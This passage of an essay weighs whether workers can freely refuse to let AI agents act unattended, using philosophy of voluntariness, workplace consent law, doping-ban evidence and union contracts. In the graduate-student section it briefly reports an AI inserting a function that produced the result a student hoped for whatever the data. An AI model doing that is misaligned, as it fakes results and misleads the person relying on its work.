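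A basic income would let the freelancer with debts turn down jobs that leave no time for checking. It would do less for a 50-year-old programmer who refused to use unattended agents and could then find only warehouse work. She would have food and shelter, but would lose a trade she had practised for half her life. That seems too much to expect of someone who only wants to review an agent's actions before it takes them, so an acceptable alternative for skilled workers probably has to meet more than basic needs. Moving to a similar firm for 5% less pay would be acceptable by almost any standard.

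Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about whether moral reasons can make an option unacceptable. Colburn thinks only harm to the chooser can. A strong swimmer who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby may feel there is no acceptable alternative, but Colburn thinks it would be odd to call the rescue non-voluntary. Olsaretti replies that the moral character of the options should count too.

Suppose a dosimetrist stops checking routine parts of AI-drafted radiation plans because checking every part would make patients wait dangerously long for treatment. She would suffer no harm herself by working more slowly, so on Colburn's view her choice is voluntary. On Olsaretti's view it may not be, which would give her a better case for asking the hospital to share the blame if she missed an error. That request seems fair whichever definition is right, because the hospital decides how many dosimetrists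 to employ.

### Is the standard too vague or too broad?

The standard gives clear answers for the engineer with savings and for the freelancer who couldn't pay the rent, even though nobody can say exactly how many dollars, or how long a commute, would make an alternative unacceptable. Unemployment offices make similar judgments without an exact definition. They decide which job offers a claimant can turn down and still keep benefits, based on factors such as the claimant's training, previous pay and distance from the job.

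The more serious worry is that the definition makes most employment non-voluntary, since most people would lose their homes if they stopped working. In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a hostile review of Olsaretti's book, de Jasay complains that people in her scheme can be forced without anyone forcing them. He also objects that she treats a worker who must take a job at any wage like a man who hands over money at gunpoint.

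Having to work doesn't mean having to take one particular job or work in one particular way. A programmer with four decent offers needs a wage, but whichever job she takes, it isn't because she has no acceptable alternative. The definition is more useful for a narrow question, such as whether she could refuse to leave an agent unattended, than for judging employment as a whole. It implies that many very poor people take their jobs non-voluntarily, which is plausible.

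Bornschein points out that if contracts were binding only when both sides agreed voluntarily, courts would have to refuse to enforce contracts with people who had no acceptable alternative. This would make it even harder for the very poor to earn or borrow their way out of poverty. The indebted freelancer, for example, needs his contract to be enforceable so that the client has to pay him.

Bornschein also imagines that workers with no alternative to a hazardous job form a union, which wins them better conditions but requires everyone to pay dues. The workers would owe those dues non-voluntarily, just as they had accepted the hazards. A union rule that everyone must approve an agent's actions would also bind them non-voluntarily. Lack of voluntariness therefore can't be enough to make an arrangement wrong, but it is a reason to examine whether the terms are fair instead of relying on the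 worker's agreement.

### Cohen's locked room

Olsaretti's definition considers one person's alternatives at a time, which leaves something out in a case devised by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Anyone may use it to leave, but the door will then lock permanently behind that person. Nobody tries. Each of the ten is free to leave, but only because the other nine stay. Cohen said that they are collectively unfree.

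*Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (Cohen, 1985) addresses the claim that workers under capitalism are free because any of them can start a business and stop working for others. It defends the view that each worker is free to leave the working class, since there are more ways out than workers trying to take them. But if all of them tried, most would fail.

*Does collective unfreedom matter?* replies that no separate concept of collective unfreedom is needed, because each prisoner is already unfree as an individual. Any of the others could lock them in forever, and a prisoner could prevent this only by leaving first and trapping everyone else. This view also avoids having to decide which of the countless groups a person belongs to, such as everyone with the same surname, can be unfree in their own right.

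Workers on a team may often be able to keep approvals if they all do so, even when any one of them would be at too great a disadvantage doing it alone. In the worked example with a small absolute gain, a worker who abstains alone loses 6 points, but nobody loses anything if the whole team abstains.

| Situation | One person alone | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's locked room | Can leave | Can't leave |
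| A small market for hand-checked code | Can move into it | Can't all move into it |
| A team whose slowest members lose their jobs | Can't keep approvals without an unacceptable loss | Can keep approvals if the manager lowers targets to match |

The difference affects what would help. The prisoners can't all get out by agreeing, because the door lets only one person through. The team can agree to keep approvals, but giving each member a personal right to keep them may change very little, since a member who uses that right alone loses their job. The agreement also has to include people at rival firms as well as colleagues.

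The idea that individuals have power over one another also fits the team less well than the room, where one prisoner can trap the other nine. In a team of eleven with the same payoffs, each worker loses only 0.6 points when one colleague drops approvals, and loses the full 6 points only when all ten colleagues do. No single colleague has much power over the others, but the manager who sets the targets does.

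Cohen's original point applies to niches for unassisted work. Imagine 1,000 freelance programmers and enough demand from hospitals and banks for code that a person has checked step by step to give 50 of them a good living. If 20 freelancers want to work that way, all of them can. If 400 want to, each could still move into the niche if enough others stayed out, but 350 of them will miss out however hard they try.

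Telling a reluctant freelancer to find clients who value careful work may therefore help that person without solving the problem for freelancers in general. But a niche, unlike the locked room, can grow. If unattended agents made expensive mistakes, more clients would pay for checking, and the 50 places might become 500.

### Two tests of consent at work

Consent is one of the grounds on which European privacy law allows a company to use someone's personal data, so regulators have had to decide whether employees can consent freely. In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing or risking harm. It concluded that employers should not rely on consent for most uses of staff data.

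The board allows exceptions where refusing has no bad consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to record part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there for permission. Those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming, so the consent of those who agree can be valid.

The guidelines concern personal data, so they don't cover who may decide what an AI agent does. But by analogy with the film crew example, the programmer's signature would count as free consent only if the employer offered the alternative of a workload that someone who approves the agent's actions can finish, with the same pay and prospects. That is much more expensive than moving a desk, and many employers would refuse.

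Britain has tested individual consent on a larger scale. Since 1998 the law has limited the average working week to 48 hours, but workers can sign an agreement to work longer. They can cancel it later, and employers cannot legally punish them for refusing to sign. *Opting Out of the 48-Hour Week* (2003), by the legal scholars Catherine Barnard, Simon Deakin and Richard Hobbs, found that the opt-out was widely used and that the limit had done little to change Britain's long hours.

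Many workers who sign an opt-out presumably want the overtime pay, so widespread use of opt-outs doesn't prove that workers had no choice. The timing of the request can matter more than its wording. In 2004 the European Commission proposed to cancel any opt-out that a worker signed with the employment contract or during probation, when refusing is hardest, but the proposal never became law.

A worker who refuses to sign still has to compete with colleagues who signed. If those colleagues work 60 hours and the manager promotes whoever produces most, the legal protection doesn't make up for the worker's lower output. A personal right to keep approving an agent's actions would have the same weakness.

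### Graduate students who felt they had to use AI

*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on why people keep using AI they distrust. It draws on interviews with 36 graduate student workers at a large US research university, conducted between May and September 2025. All but one used language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The interviews were about using AI, mostly for writing, summarising and programming, not about letting agents act unattended.

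Of the 36 participants, 28 mentioned relying on AI too much and 20 worried that their thinking would deteriorate. One doctoral student had let ChatGPT write so much statistical code that the student forgot how to set up a basic data table. Later, a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, because the AI had inserted a function that generated the result the student hoped to see.

Viana and colleagues conclude that the students worked in "a coerced-use regime where tool use is mandatory". They argue that people who were simply satisfied with AI wouldn't need so many precautions and excuses. The students checked answers elsewhere, hid their use from supervisors and made rules about which tasks to keep for themselves. One said that in a competitive market, anyone who didn't use AI would lose out to somebody who did.

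The interviews show pressure to use AI, but "mandatory" is too strong. One participant used no AI, and the paper reports no penalty for this. Another 22 had stopped using it for particular tasks. When participants justified their use, 29 mentioned efficiency, 17 their institution's demands, and 15 what their peers did. People also take precautions with tools they use willingly, such as wearing a seat belt when they drive, so taking precautions with AI doesn't show that a worker was forced to use it.

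Olsaretti's definition gives a more precise result because it requires looking at each person's alternatives. One participant had a rule against using AI for brainstorming but broke it once, when exhausted, out of time and unable to take a break. That choice may well have been non-voluntary. But the student who used AI to avoid the tedium of making plots had other ways to make them.

It is harder to judge whether the students who had learned English as a foreign language chose freely. Nine of these 15 said that AI reduced their disadvantage relative to native speakers, and one pointed out that no writing tutor was available. If bad English could end these students' careers, some of them may have had no acceptable alternative to using AI. The university could give them one by paying for tutors, without restricting AI for students who like it.

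A shared rule helped at least one participant refuse AI, which the participant had found difficult to do alone. The student who had forgotten how to set up a data table was trying to use AI less when their lab banned it for entering data and generating text. The student said the ban created some fear and stigma but made it easier to keep a healthy relationship with the tool.

The sample came from a single university, and volunteers with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to take part. Graduate students also depend heavily on their supervisors, and their work is meant to prove their ability. A programmer whose customers only want correct bills may face different pressure.

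### Penalties for using AI

Refusing AI can also benefit workers. Experiments led by Samuel Meyers found that supervisors are much less willing to trust a report from an employee who has used AI. Other research finds similar penalties in pay.

*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants. In one, participants imagined hiring a graphic designer to make an advertisement in about an hour. They offered an average of $47 if the description didn't mention AI, but $33 if the designer was going to use it. Participants made similar cuts for salaried designers, long-standing collaborators, and real gig workers who were paid real money. They thought people who used AI deserved less credit. That belief had less effect on pay where an employment contract made a cut harder to justify.

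A lower price for each job doesn't necessarily make AI users poorer. If AI let the designer finish two advertisements an hour instead of one, and there was enough work, the designer would earn $66 an hour at $33 each, compared with $47 without AI. The pay penalty protects people who refuse AI only when it outweighs the gain in speed.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested how people behave when others can see how much they rely on AI. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online job marketplace, to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their mind. An evaluator helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

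Workers whose reliance on AI was visible switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for workers whose reliance was private. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They had reason to worry about how switching looked. When Almog later asked workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, although they were paid for choosing the most accurate partner.

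This study addresses authority more directly than most studies of AI use, because the workers were deciding whether to put the AI's judgment before their own. Being watched made them rely more on their own judgment, but it also made their work worse. A client who rewards workers for overruling AI may therefore be paying them to look independent rather than to do better work.

These penalties apply to AI use that other people can see, but anyone who finishes early gets the rewards for speed. Workers may therefore gain the most by using AI without telling anyone.

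### Refusing in full, in part, in secret or by leaving

Many workers still don't use AI. Hartley and colleagues found that roughly 35% to 39% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs at the end of 2025. Even where employers provide AI tools, Gallup found that only 46% of non-managers used them at least a few times a week. But SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey by an association of human resources professionals, found that 45% of early-career workers felt pressure to use AI. None of these figures measures how many workers could safely refuse to leave an agent unattended.

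When everyone else on a team has handed over authority, a worker loses the most by refusing completely. In the worked example, where autonomy levels run from 0 to 1 and everyone else is at 1, a worker who goes back to approving every action (level 0) gets −4, compared with −1 for going back halfway, to 0.5, and 0 for staying with the others. The numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern is why partial refusal is usually easier. For example, a programmer might let an agent edit files and run tests, and insist on approving only changes to the live billing database.

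Most people with doubts about AI seem to choose partial refusal. In the graduate interviews, 35 of the 36 participants set limits on what they used it for. But self-imposed limits can give way under a deadline, as the exhausted student's did.

Workers can also hide their AI use. Fifteen of the graduate students told some people about theirs and not others. Hiding it avoids the penalties for using AI but risks exposure. Oliver Schilke, who studies trust in organisations, says in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that people lose others' trust when they admit to using AI and lose even more when someone else exposes them. It is unclear whether this effect will last as AI becomes more common, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

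A worker may also refuse secretly. A programmer could check every command before approving it and make up the lost time in the evenings. She would keep control of her work and her standing in the team. But her manager would see only that she had met the target, and would have no reason to think it too high for someone who checks. Each worker who does this makes it a little harder for the next to refuse openly.

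Leaving is the clearest way to refuse, but it may mean taking a lower-paid job. Hartley and colleagues found that in December 2024, before agents were common, about 20% of US workers earning under $50,000 used generative AI at work, compared with nearly half of those earning over $200,000. This suggests that people who leave a job to avoid AI will have more options among lower-paid jobs. Someone who objects only to unattended agents has a wider choice, because an employer may use AI heavily and still want people to approve what it does.

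### A test for a particular job

To find out whether a worker is free to refuse, it helps to start with a specific refusal, such as approving every change to live customer data for the next three months. Four questions then cover most of what matters:

1. **What would happen to this worker?** The best evidence is what happened to someone who tried it. The manager's written answer is useful too, if it says what targets would apply. A general statement that AI is optional is worth very little.
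2. **Could the worker reasonably be expected to live with that?** The answer should take account of savings, debts, dependants and other jobs in the same trade. How much more colleagues earn doesn't matter here.
3. **Would the worker hand over the authority anyway?** If so, the choice is voluntary, however bad the alternative would have been.
4. **Would the answer to the first question change if colleagues refused too?** If the whole team could refuse safely but one person couldn't, an individual right to refuse won't be enough. If one person could refuse but the whole team couldn't, that person's success says little about anyone else's options.

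Suppose the programmer with the billing software stops leaving her agent unattended for three months. She finishes 10% less work and loses a $1,500 bonus, but keeps her job. If she then goes back to leaving the agent unattended, she does so voluntarily, though she may still think the bonus scheme is unfair. Suppose instead that her company dismisses whoever finishes least, that she has two children to support, and that every local firm with a vacancy works the same way. She signs the form for these reasons, and would tear it up if her colleagues did the same and the manager lowered the target. Although she knew what she was agreeing to, her signature isn't evidence that she could have refused.

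## Bans, limits and collective agreements

The programmer who would tear up her form if her colleagues did the same needs a rule that binds all of them. Sport has had such a rule for more than twenty years, so it offers the best evidence on the burdens of a shared rule and how many people break it.

### How anti-doping rules work

The World Anti-Doping Code, which dates from 2003 and is maintained by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), applies the same rules to athletes whatever their sport or nationality. WADA publishes a list of prohibited substances and methods, which it reviews every year. Anti-doping agencies test athletes in and out of competition, and many top athletes have to report their whereabouts so that testers can find them without warning.

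The Code also imposes strict liability, so a prohibited substance in an athlete's sample is a violation even if the athlete didn't mean to take it. Intention and carelessness mainly affect the penalty. According to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, a positive test is a violation even if the athlete took the substance before the rules applied to them.

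Without strict liability, anti-doping agencies would have to prove what an athlete knew, which is rarely possible. But the rule also catches athletes who swallowed a contaminated supplement. WADA accepts that this is a real problem but notes that many athletes who did dope use contamination as an excuse.

A revised Code, which WADA approved on 5 December 2025 according to Sport Integrity Australia, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The guide, written shortly before the vote, describes several changes that soften strict liability:

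- Athletes can already get a reduced penalty, from a reprimand to a two-year ban, by showing that a contaminated product caused the positive test. The new Code extends this to other sources, such as intimate contact with someone who had used the substance.
- Athletes who can't identify the source may have a four-year ban cut to two if reliable scientific evidence rules out intentional use.
- Athletes who take certain recreational drugs out of competition, for reasons unrelated to sport, get a two-month ban. At present they get three months, or one if they complete a treatment programme.

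WADA says some countries fear that others protect their own stars, and that investigators have proved such protection in high-profile cases such as Russia's. After an inquiry into a case involving Chinese swimmers, WADA's new Code requires an anti-doping agency to consult an independent expert before it drops a positive test without the usual procedure. A company that polices its own limits on AI agents would also be tempted to protect its best performers, since it profits when they break those limits.

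Enforcement also intrudes on athletes' lives. Agencies will be able to keep records of an athlete's whereabouts for ten years. In a WADA consultation that drew more than 600 responses from athletes and athlete commissions, 32% had concerns about this and 43% had none. Governments back the system with law, as Australia did in October 2026 with an act to implement the new Code (Sport Integrity Australia, *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards*).

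### How many athletes dope anyway

A ban helps the athletes who want it only if enough of their rivals obey it. Laboratories find banned substances in 1–2% of samples, according to *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), but tests miss many newer methods. For that study, Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

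Few athletes would admit to doping if asked directly, so the researchers used a randomised-response method, which Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) describe in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" referred to.

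The researchers could still estimate how many athletes had doped. Suppose 1,000 athletes took part and 450 answered yes. About a third, or 333, would have had the harmless question, and half of those, about 167, would have answered yes to it. The other 283 yes answers must have come from the 667 athletes who had the doping question, so about 42% of them had doped.

An estimated 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. After checking how much respondents who guessed or disobeyed the instructions could have distorted these estimates, the researchers concluded that at least 30% and 45% had doped. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a 2026 review, reports that only 0.5% and 3.6% of tests at the two events were positive.

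*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) challenged these estimates with a second survey from the same events. Petróczi had also worked on the original study. In the second survey, athletes read four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. This gave much lower estimates of 21.2% and 10.6%. Most other indirect surveys of elite athletes had also produced figures between 0% and 25%.

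The second method badly underestimated the use of dietary supplements. It put the figure at 8.6% for athletes at the Pan-Arab Games, while other research puts it at about 70% for elite athletes. Ulrich and colleagues suspect that athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. When the researchers reanalysed the same answers to allow for miscounting, their doping estimates rose to at least 36.7% and 39.9%.

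The supplement result is a good reason to distrust the low figures, but it doesn't prove the high ones. Each team was defending a method it had helped to develop or apply. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, shares several authors with the challenge. It estimates that 22.6% of competitive athletes in studies covering several sports had doped at some point in their lives. These include athletes well below world-championship level.

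Even the lowest estimates are well above the share of positive tests, so many athletes were escaping detection in 2011. Ulrich and colleagues stress that their figures don't show how common doping is today. Targeted testing may have helped since. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that doping was no more common in sports the US agency considers high-risk than in others, and suggests heavier testing there could be the reason.

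A ban can be worth having even if some workers break it. In the worked example with a small absolute gain, each worker gets −3 if everyone hands over authority. If 30% of colleagues break a ban, a worker who obeys it loses 30% of the positional stake of 6 and gets −1.8. If half of them break it, the obedient worker gets −3, the same as without a ban.

### The case for safe limits

In 2004 the philosopher Julian Savulescu and two colleagues, Bennett Foddy and Megan Clayton, argued that sport should test athletes' health instead of testing for drugs. Their main example was erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells and so improves endurance. Training at altitude has the same effect and is legal. Too many red cells can cause a stroke or heart attack, but a blood test can directly measure the percentage of the blood they make up. Cycling already had a limit of 50%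 for men. Under the proposal, riders below a safe limit could race whether they had raised their red cell level by training or by taking EPO.

This approach protects riders from dangerous levels whatever the cause, and testers wouldn't have to work out whether the extra red blood cells came from altitude or doping. It also respects the choice of athletes who understand the risk and want to take it.

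Devine, in *Against Doping in Sport*, replies that a free choice is hard to guarantee. Coaches, parents, clubs and governments may push athletes to take drugs, especially those who are young, poor or near the end of a contract. Some athletes take drugs unknowingly, for example in a recovery drink. To make sure that each athlete had freely agreed, officials would have to monitor athletes' private lives even more closely than they do now, so Devine thinks a ban is the safer policy.

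Devine also argues that if sport allowed drugs, rich countries would get the safest drugs and the best doctors. Supporters of allowing drugs point out that these countries already get the best coaches and equipment. Devine answers that existing unfairness is no reason to add more, but concedes that sport could instead allow drugs and reduce some other unfairness.

Chwang worries that if doping were allowed, competition would push doses up, because EPO and steroids keep improving performance well past the point where they become dangerous. An enforced limit on doses would stop this, but athletes would still gain by exceeding it, so sport would still need testers. Everyone who wanted to win would also have a reason to take the maximum allowed dose.

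Savulescu's proposal works best where one measurement tracks the danger, as the share of red cells in the blood does for EPO. No similar measurement exists for AI agents. An employer can count the actions an agent took without approval, but deleting a customer database would count the same as running a harmless test.

### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026, 42 athletes competed in Las Vegas at the first Enhanced Games, where the organisers allowed drugs that other sports ban. According to the organisers, 38 of them had doped for eight weeks under medical supervision (Muller, 2026, *Enhanced Games*). Winners received $250,000, and anyone who beat a world record got a $1 million bonus.

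Aron D'Souza, the founder of the Enhanced Games, had promised performances that would "redefine human limits", according to Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026). In 22 events, only the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat a world record. He swam 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, wearing a type of swimsuit that the Olympics banned long ago. Three athletes who said they were drug-free won their events, according to Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026). One of them, the sprinter Fred Kerley, ran 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, which would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final.

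The results don't show that the drugs fail, because the organisers recruited a small field, many of them past their best, and nobody compared them with similar athletes who had trained just as hard without drugs. The eight-week course was also short, and the health effects may take years to appear. The drug-free wins do show that allowing drugs need not make abstaining hopeless in every event, though a weak field is easier to beat than the world's best athletes on the same drugs.

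The parent company of the Enhanced Games also lost $61.9 million in the second quarter on revenue of $17.7 million, according to Front Office Sports' *Enhanced Games Parent Company Posts $62M Loss After Debut Event* (2026). The company blamed the cost of the Games, a merger and a clinical trial, among other things. It plans another Games in 2027 but is moving money into supplements, online medical services and smaller events.

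Sports federations protected the official doping ban by controlling what counts as a world record. Anyone can stage a race with drugs, but the federations refused to recognise Gkolomeev's time. World Aquatics, the swimming federation, called the event a "circus, built on short-cuts". A software company that ignores its rivals' limits on AI agents doesn't need this kind of recognition, because customers can still buy its software.

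### Whether a ban is paternalistic or coercive

A ban stops people from doing something they might choose to do, so it needs a defence. Chwang accepts that his argument for banning doping aims at athletes' welfare, but says that paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, is objectionable only if it goes against their will. Athletes would rather ban doping for everyone than permit it for everyone, so the ban gives them what they want.

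He gives two replies to the objection that a doping ban is coercive. First, a league offers athletes a place on condition that they don't dope, much as it might require socks of a certain colour. They didn't have that place before, so the condition makes the offer less attractive but doesn't turn it into a threat. Second, the ban gives athletes an option that none could create alone, a competition in which nobody dopes.

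His comparison with socks proves too much when applied to employment. An employer could offer a programmer a job on condition that they leave agents unattended, and by the same reasoning that would be a mere offer. The comparison also fits new recruits better than existing staff, who may lose their jobs if they reject a new condition.

A ban differs from such an order because the people it binds want it, but that defence fails for anyone who doesn't. Chwang says a ban needs only the support of most athletes, because lifting it would harm some of them and otherwise only change who wins the prizes. But a programmer who enjoys leaving agents unattended isn't trying to take a prize from anyone else, and gets more done for customers. If most of a team felt that way, a ban on unattended agents would be paternalistic towards them.

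Chwang also limits his conclusion to private sports organisations and takes no position on whether a state should force them to ban doping. A law restricting the use of agents would therefore need a further argument, such as the need to protect patients or customers.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI agents

Work with AI agents only partly meets the conditions that give a ban on doping in sport a chance of working. In sport, one body governs the whole competition, testers can detect much of the forbidden conduct, and spectators lose little if every athlete is slightly slower.

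In sport, one governing body can set rules for all competitors. An employer can set limits on AI agents for its own staff but not for rival firms. Medicine is closer to sport because hospitals and doctors need licences, so a regulator can bind all of them at once. A union can do the same if it bargains with a whole industry.

Agents keep logs, so an employer can detect that a programmer switched approvals off much more easily than a laboratory can detect the doping drug EPO. But an employer can't tell from them whether anyone read a command before approving it. Chwang warns that banning one drug may be futile if athletes can switch to a substitute that no test can detect, and approving every command without reading it is such a substitute. A ban on unattended mode alone would also leave users free to write standing rules that approve commands automatically.

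**Little lost absolute value.** The value lost to a ban or limit varies most from job to job. If agents fix billing errors sooner when they run unattended, a ban makes customers wait longer. It could also make some work less safe, since the automatic check in Anthropic's test caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Clients would lose very little from a limit on tailored letters on a freelance site, where AI may only change who gets the job.

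Strict liability at work also has to be assigned carefully. If a programmer were liable for everything an agent did, whatever her target and however many commands she had to approve, she would become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". It makes more sense to hold the company liable, because it sets the pace and can pay for checking. European law is moving partly in this direction. Under a directive that EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for certain harms from defective software without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but a business that lost its client records would have to rely on its contract.

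### What a rule could restrain

A rule can limit the use of agents, their level of autonomy, the output an employer expects, or the penalty for refusing. In the worked example, where the absolute gain is 2 and the cost is 5, the positional stake of 6 makes everyone hand over authority. If the employer cut the stake to 2, for example by paying smaller bonuses for rank and no longer dismissing whoever finishes least, nobody would gain by switching the approvals off, and the team would return to 0 without any rule about agents.

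A smaller stake also helps when workers differ in how much they mind handing over authority. In the version of the example where one worker minds more than the others, that worker gives in and gets −2. With a stake of 1 instead of 6, the same worker could keep the approvals and lose only 1, while the colleagues would still leave their agents unattended and each gain about 1. A ban would spare the reluctant worker the loss of 1 but take away the colleagues' gain.

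| What the rule restrains | Help for a worker whose refusal is legal but costly | Who pays | Whether outside firms can undercut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use of agents**, such as none on payroll software | Strong, but colleagues lose a tool they may like | Employer and customers, through slower work | Easily, if they sell the same product |
| **Autonomy level**, such as approval of every change to live data | Strong if targets leave time to read, otherwise slight | Employer and customers, but less than under a full ban | Yes, unless customers value the checking |
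| **Output standard**, such as a target that careful workers can meet | Strong, and colleagues can still choose | Employer, and fast workers who lose bonuses | Yes, if rivals' prices set the pace |
| **Penalty for refusing**, such as no dismissal for keeping approvals | Protects the job, but not promotion or bonuses | Employer, and perhaps colleagues who take on extra work | Yes, but less so if few workers refuse |

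An employer can lower the stakes of competition between colleagues but has little control over the stakes of competition with other firms. If a rival halves its price, a generous target may last only until the next contract. Limits on output therefore suit firms that have some room to cut prices, while other firms need a rule that also binds their rivals.

### Required sign-off and human oversight

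Some laws already require a person to make or approve certain decisions. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary on the basis of an algorithm alone. A doctor or another qualified professional must make the decision. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care and required licensed professionals to review treatment plans that AI drafts.

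These laws restrain autonomy directly, and they bind competitors in the same state. A reviewer who insists on deciding can point to the law. The insurer pays for the reviewer's time, and eventually its customers do. But reviewers can end up signing without checking, just as users can approve permission prompts without reading them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected after an algorithm flagged it. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. If the figure is right, the doctors had the formal authority to disagree with the algorithm but no time to use it. A sign-off rule needs a limit on cases per reviewer, or at least a check on how often reviewers catch errors planted to test them.

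The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes oversight in more detail. Providers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes systems for hiring, promoting and monitoring staff, and many medical devices. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Staff may therefore not be able to rely on them yet.

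A dosimetrist could use the Act to argue that her hospital must give her time to check AI-drafted radiation plans. The programmer with the billing software probably couldn't, because an ordinary coding agent isn't on the high-risk list. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but generally not human approval of each action. The Act is fairly hard to undercut from abroad because it also applies to foreign suppliers if people in the EU use their systems' output. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems bear the cost.

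### Works councils and union contracts

German employees can elect a works council, which negotiates with the employer on their behalf. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, an arbitration board decides. Since 2021 the employer has also had to inform the council about plans to use AI, and the council can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

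Company-run agents usually log what each worker does, so these rights let a council bargain over targets and approvals, even though the law was written to deal with surveillance. But in January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Staff used it through a browser with their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did, and the court found that the council had no right to co-decide. A council can help a worker who doesn't want to refuse alone, and the employer bears most of the cost. Its agreements bind only that company, though, so a rival without a council can undercut it.

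The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, won more direct protection after a strike of almost five months in 2023. Under its contract with the major studios, a company can't require a writer to use AI software, but a writer may use it if the company agrees. Studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and they can't pay a writer less for a rewrite by treating that material as the original work.

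This contract limits both mandates and some of the competition behind them. A writer who works without AI gets at least the minimum fee for a script, and a colleague who uses AI can't win the job by charging less than that. A colleague who works faster with AI may still get hired more often. The studios pay for this protection, and because they bargain together, none of the large ones can undercut the others. Producers outside the agreement can, although the guild forbids its members to work for them. The contract ran until 1 May 2026. Unions have to defend such protections in each new round of bargaining, when members may have to choose between AI rules and better pay or health insurance.

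The clearest union limit on autonomy is in a contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in February 2025. It runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, and allows partly automated equipment under conditions that protect jobs. This is close to the limit that was best for the team in the earlier example, a cap halfway up the autonomy scale. The contract covers ports along both coasts, so one port can't undercut another, though some cargo could go through Canada or Mexico. Shippers and their customers pay for any lost efficiency. A similar limit would probably be harder to maintain for programmers, because their work can move abroad much more easily than port work can.

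### Protecting people who refuse

Few recent laws protect a worker simply for refusing to use an AI agent. In 2025, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff, and from retaliating against workers who used their rights under it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. It would still have allowed a human manager to dismiss the programmer for missing a target.

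Older American labour law may help more, but only if workers act together. It protects most private-sector employees who jointly try to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that it protected seven machinists who were fired for walking out of a freezing workshop. Programmers who jointly asked for lower targets would have a good claim to the same protection.

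American labour law protects workers much less if they stay at work and refuse only to leave their agents unattended, which is the kind of refusal most of them would want. Labour authorities generally don't protect employees who do part of their job and refuse the rest, or who deliberately work slowly. Freelancers aren't covered by labour law at all, and they may break competition law if they agree among themselves on a minimum price that covers careful checking.

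A new right could fill the gap by letting workers insist on reviewing an agent's actions where an error could seriously harm someone. To help workers who would lose out by using it, the right would have to cover targets and appraisals as well as dismissal. Otherwise it would resemble Britain's right to refuse a working week of more than 48 hours, which does not protect workers from competition with colleagues who waive it. The employer would pay for the slower work, and a narrow right would give rivals less room to undercut that employer than a general one.

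### Leaving adoption unrestricted and sharing the gains

All these limits reduce the output agents can produce. If that output is valuable, it may be better to let everyone use agents as they like and compensate the people who lose. For example, in a team of eleven, ten workers might each gain 1 when everyone hands over authority, while one worker loses 2. If each of the ten gave 0.2 to the worker who loses, that worker would be back at 0 and the others would still be ahead by 0.8 each, whereas a ban would leave all eleven at 0.

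Dockworkers on the US West Coast made a bargain of this kind in 1960. Their union let employers bring in machinery and drop work rules that had kept work crews large. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the changes. Casual workers, who weren't represented in the negotiations, didn't get the same protection.

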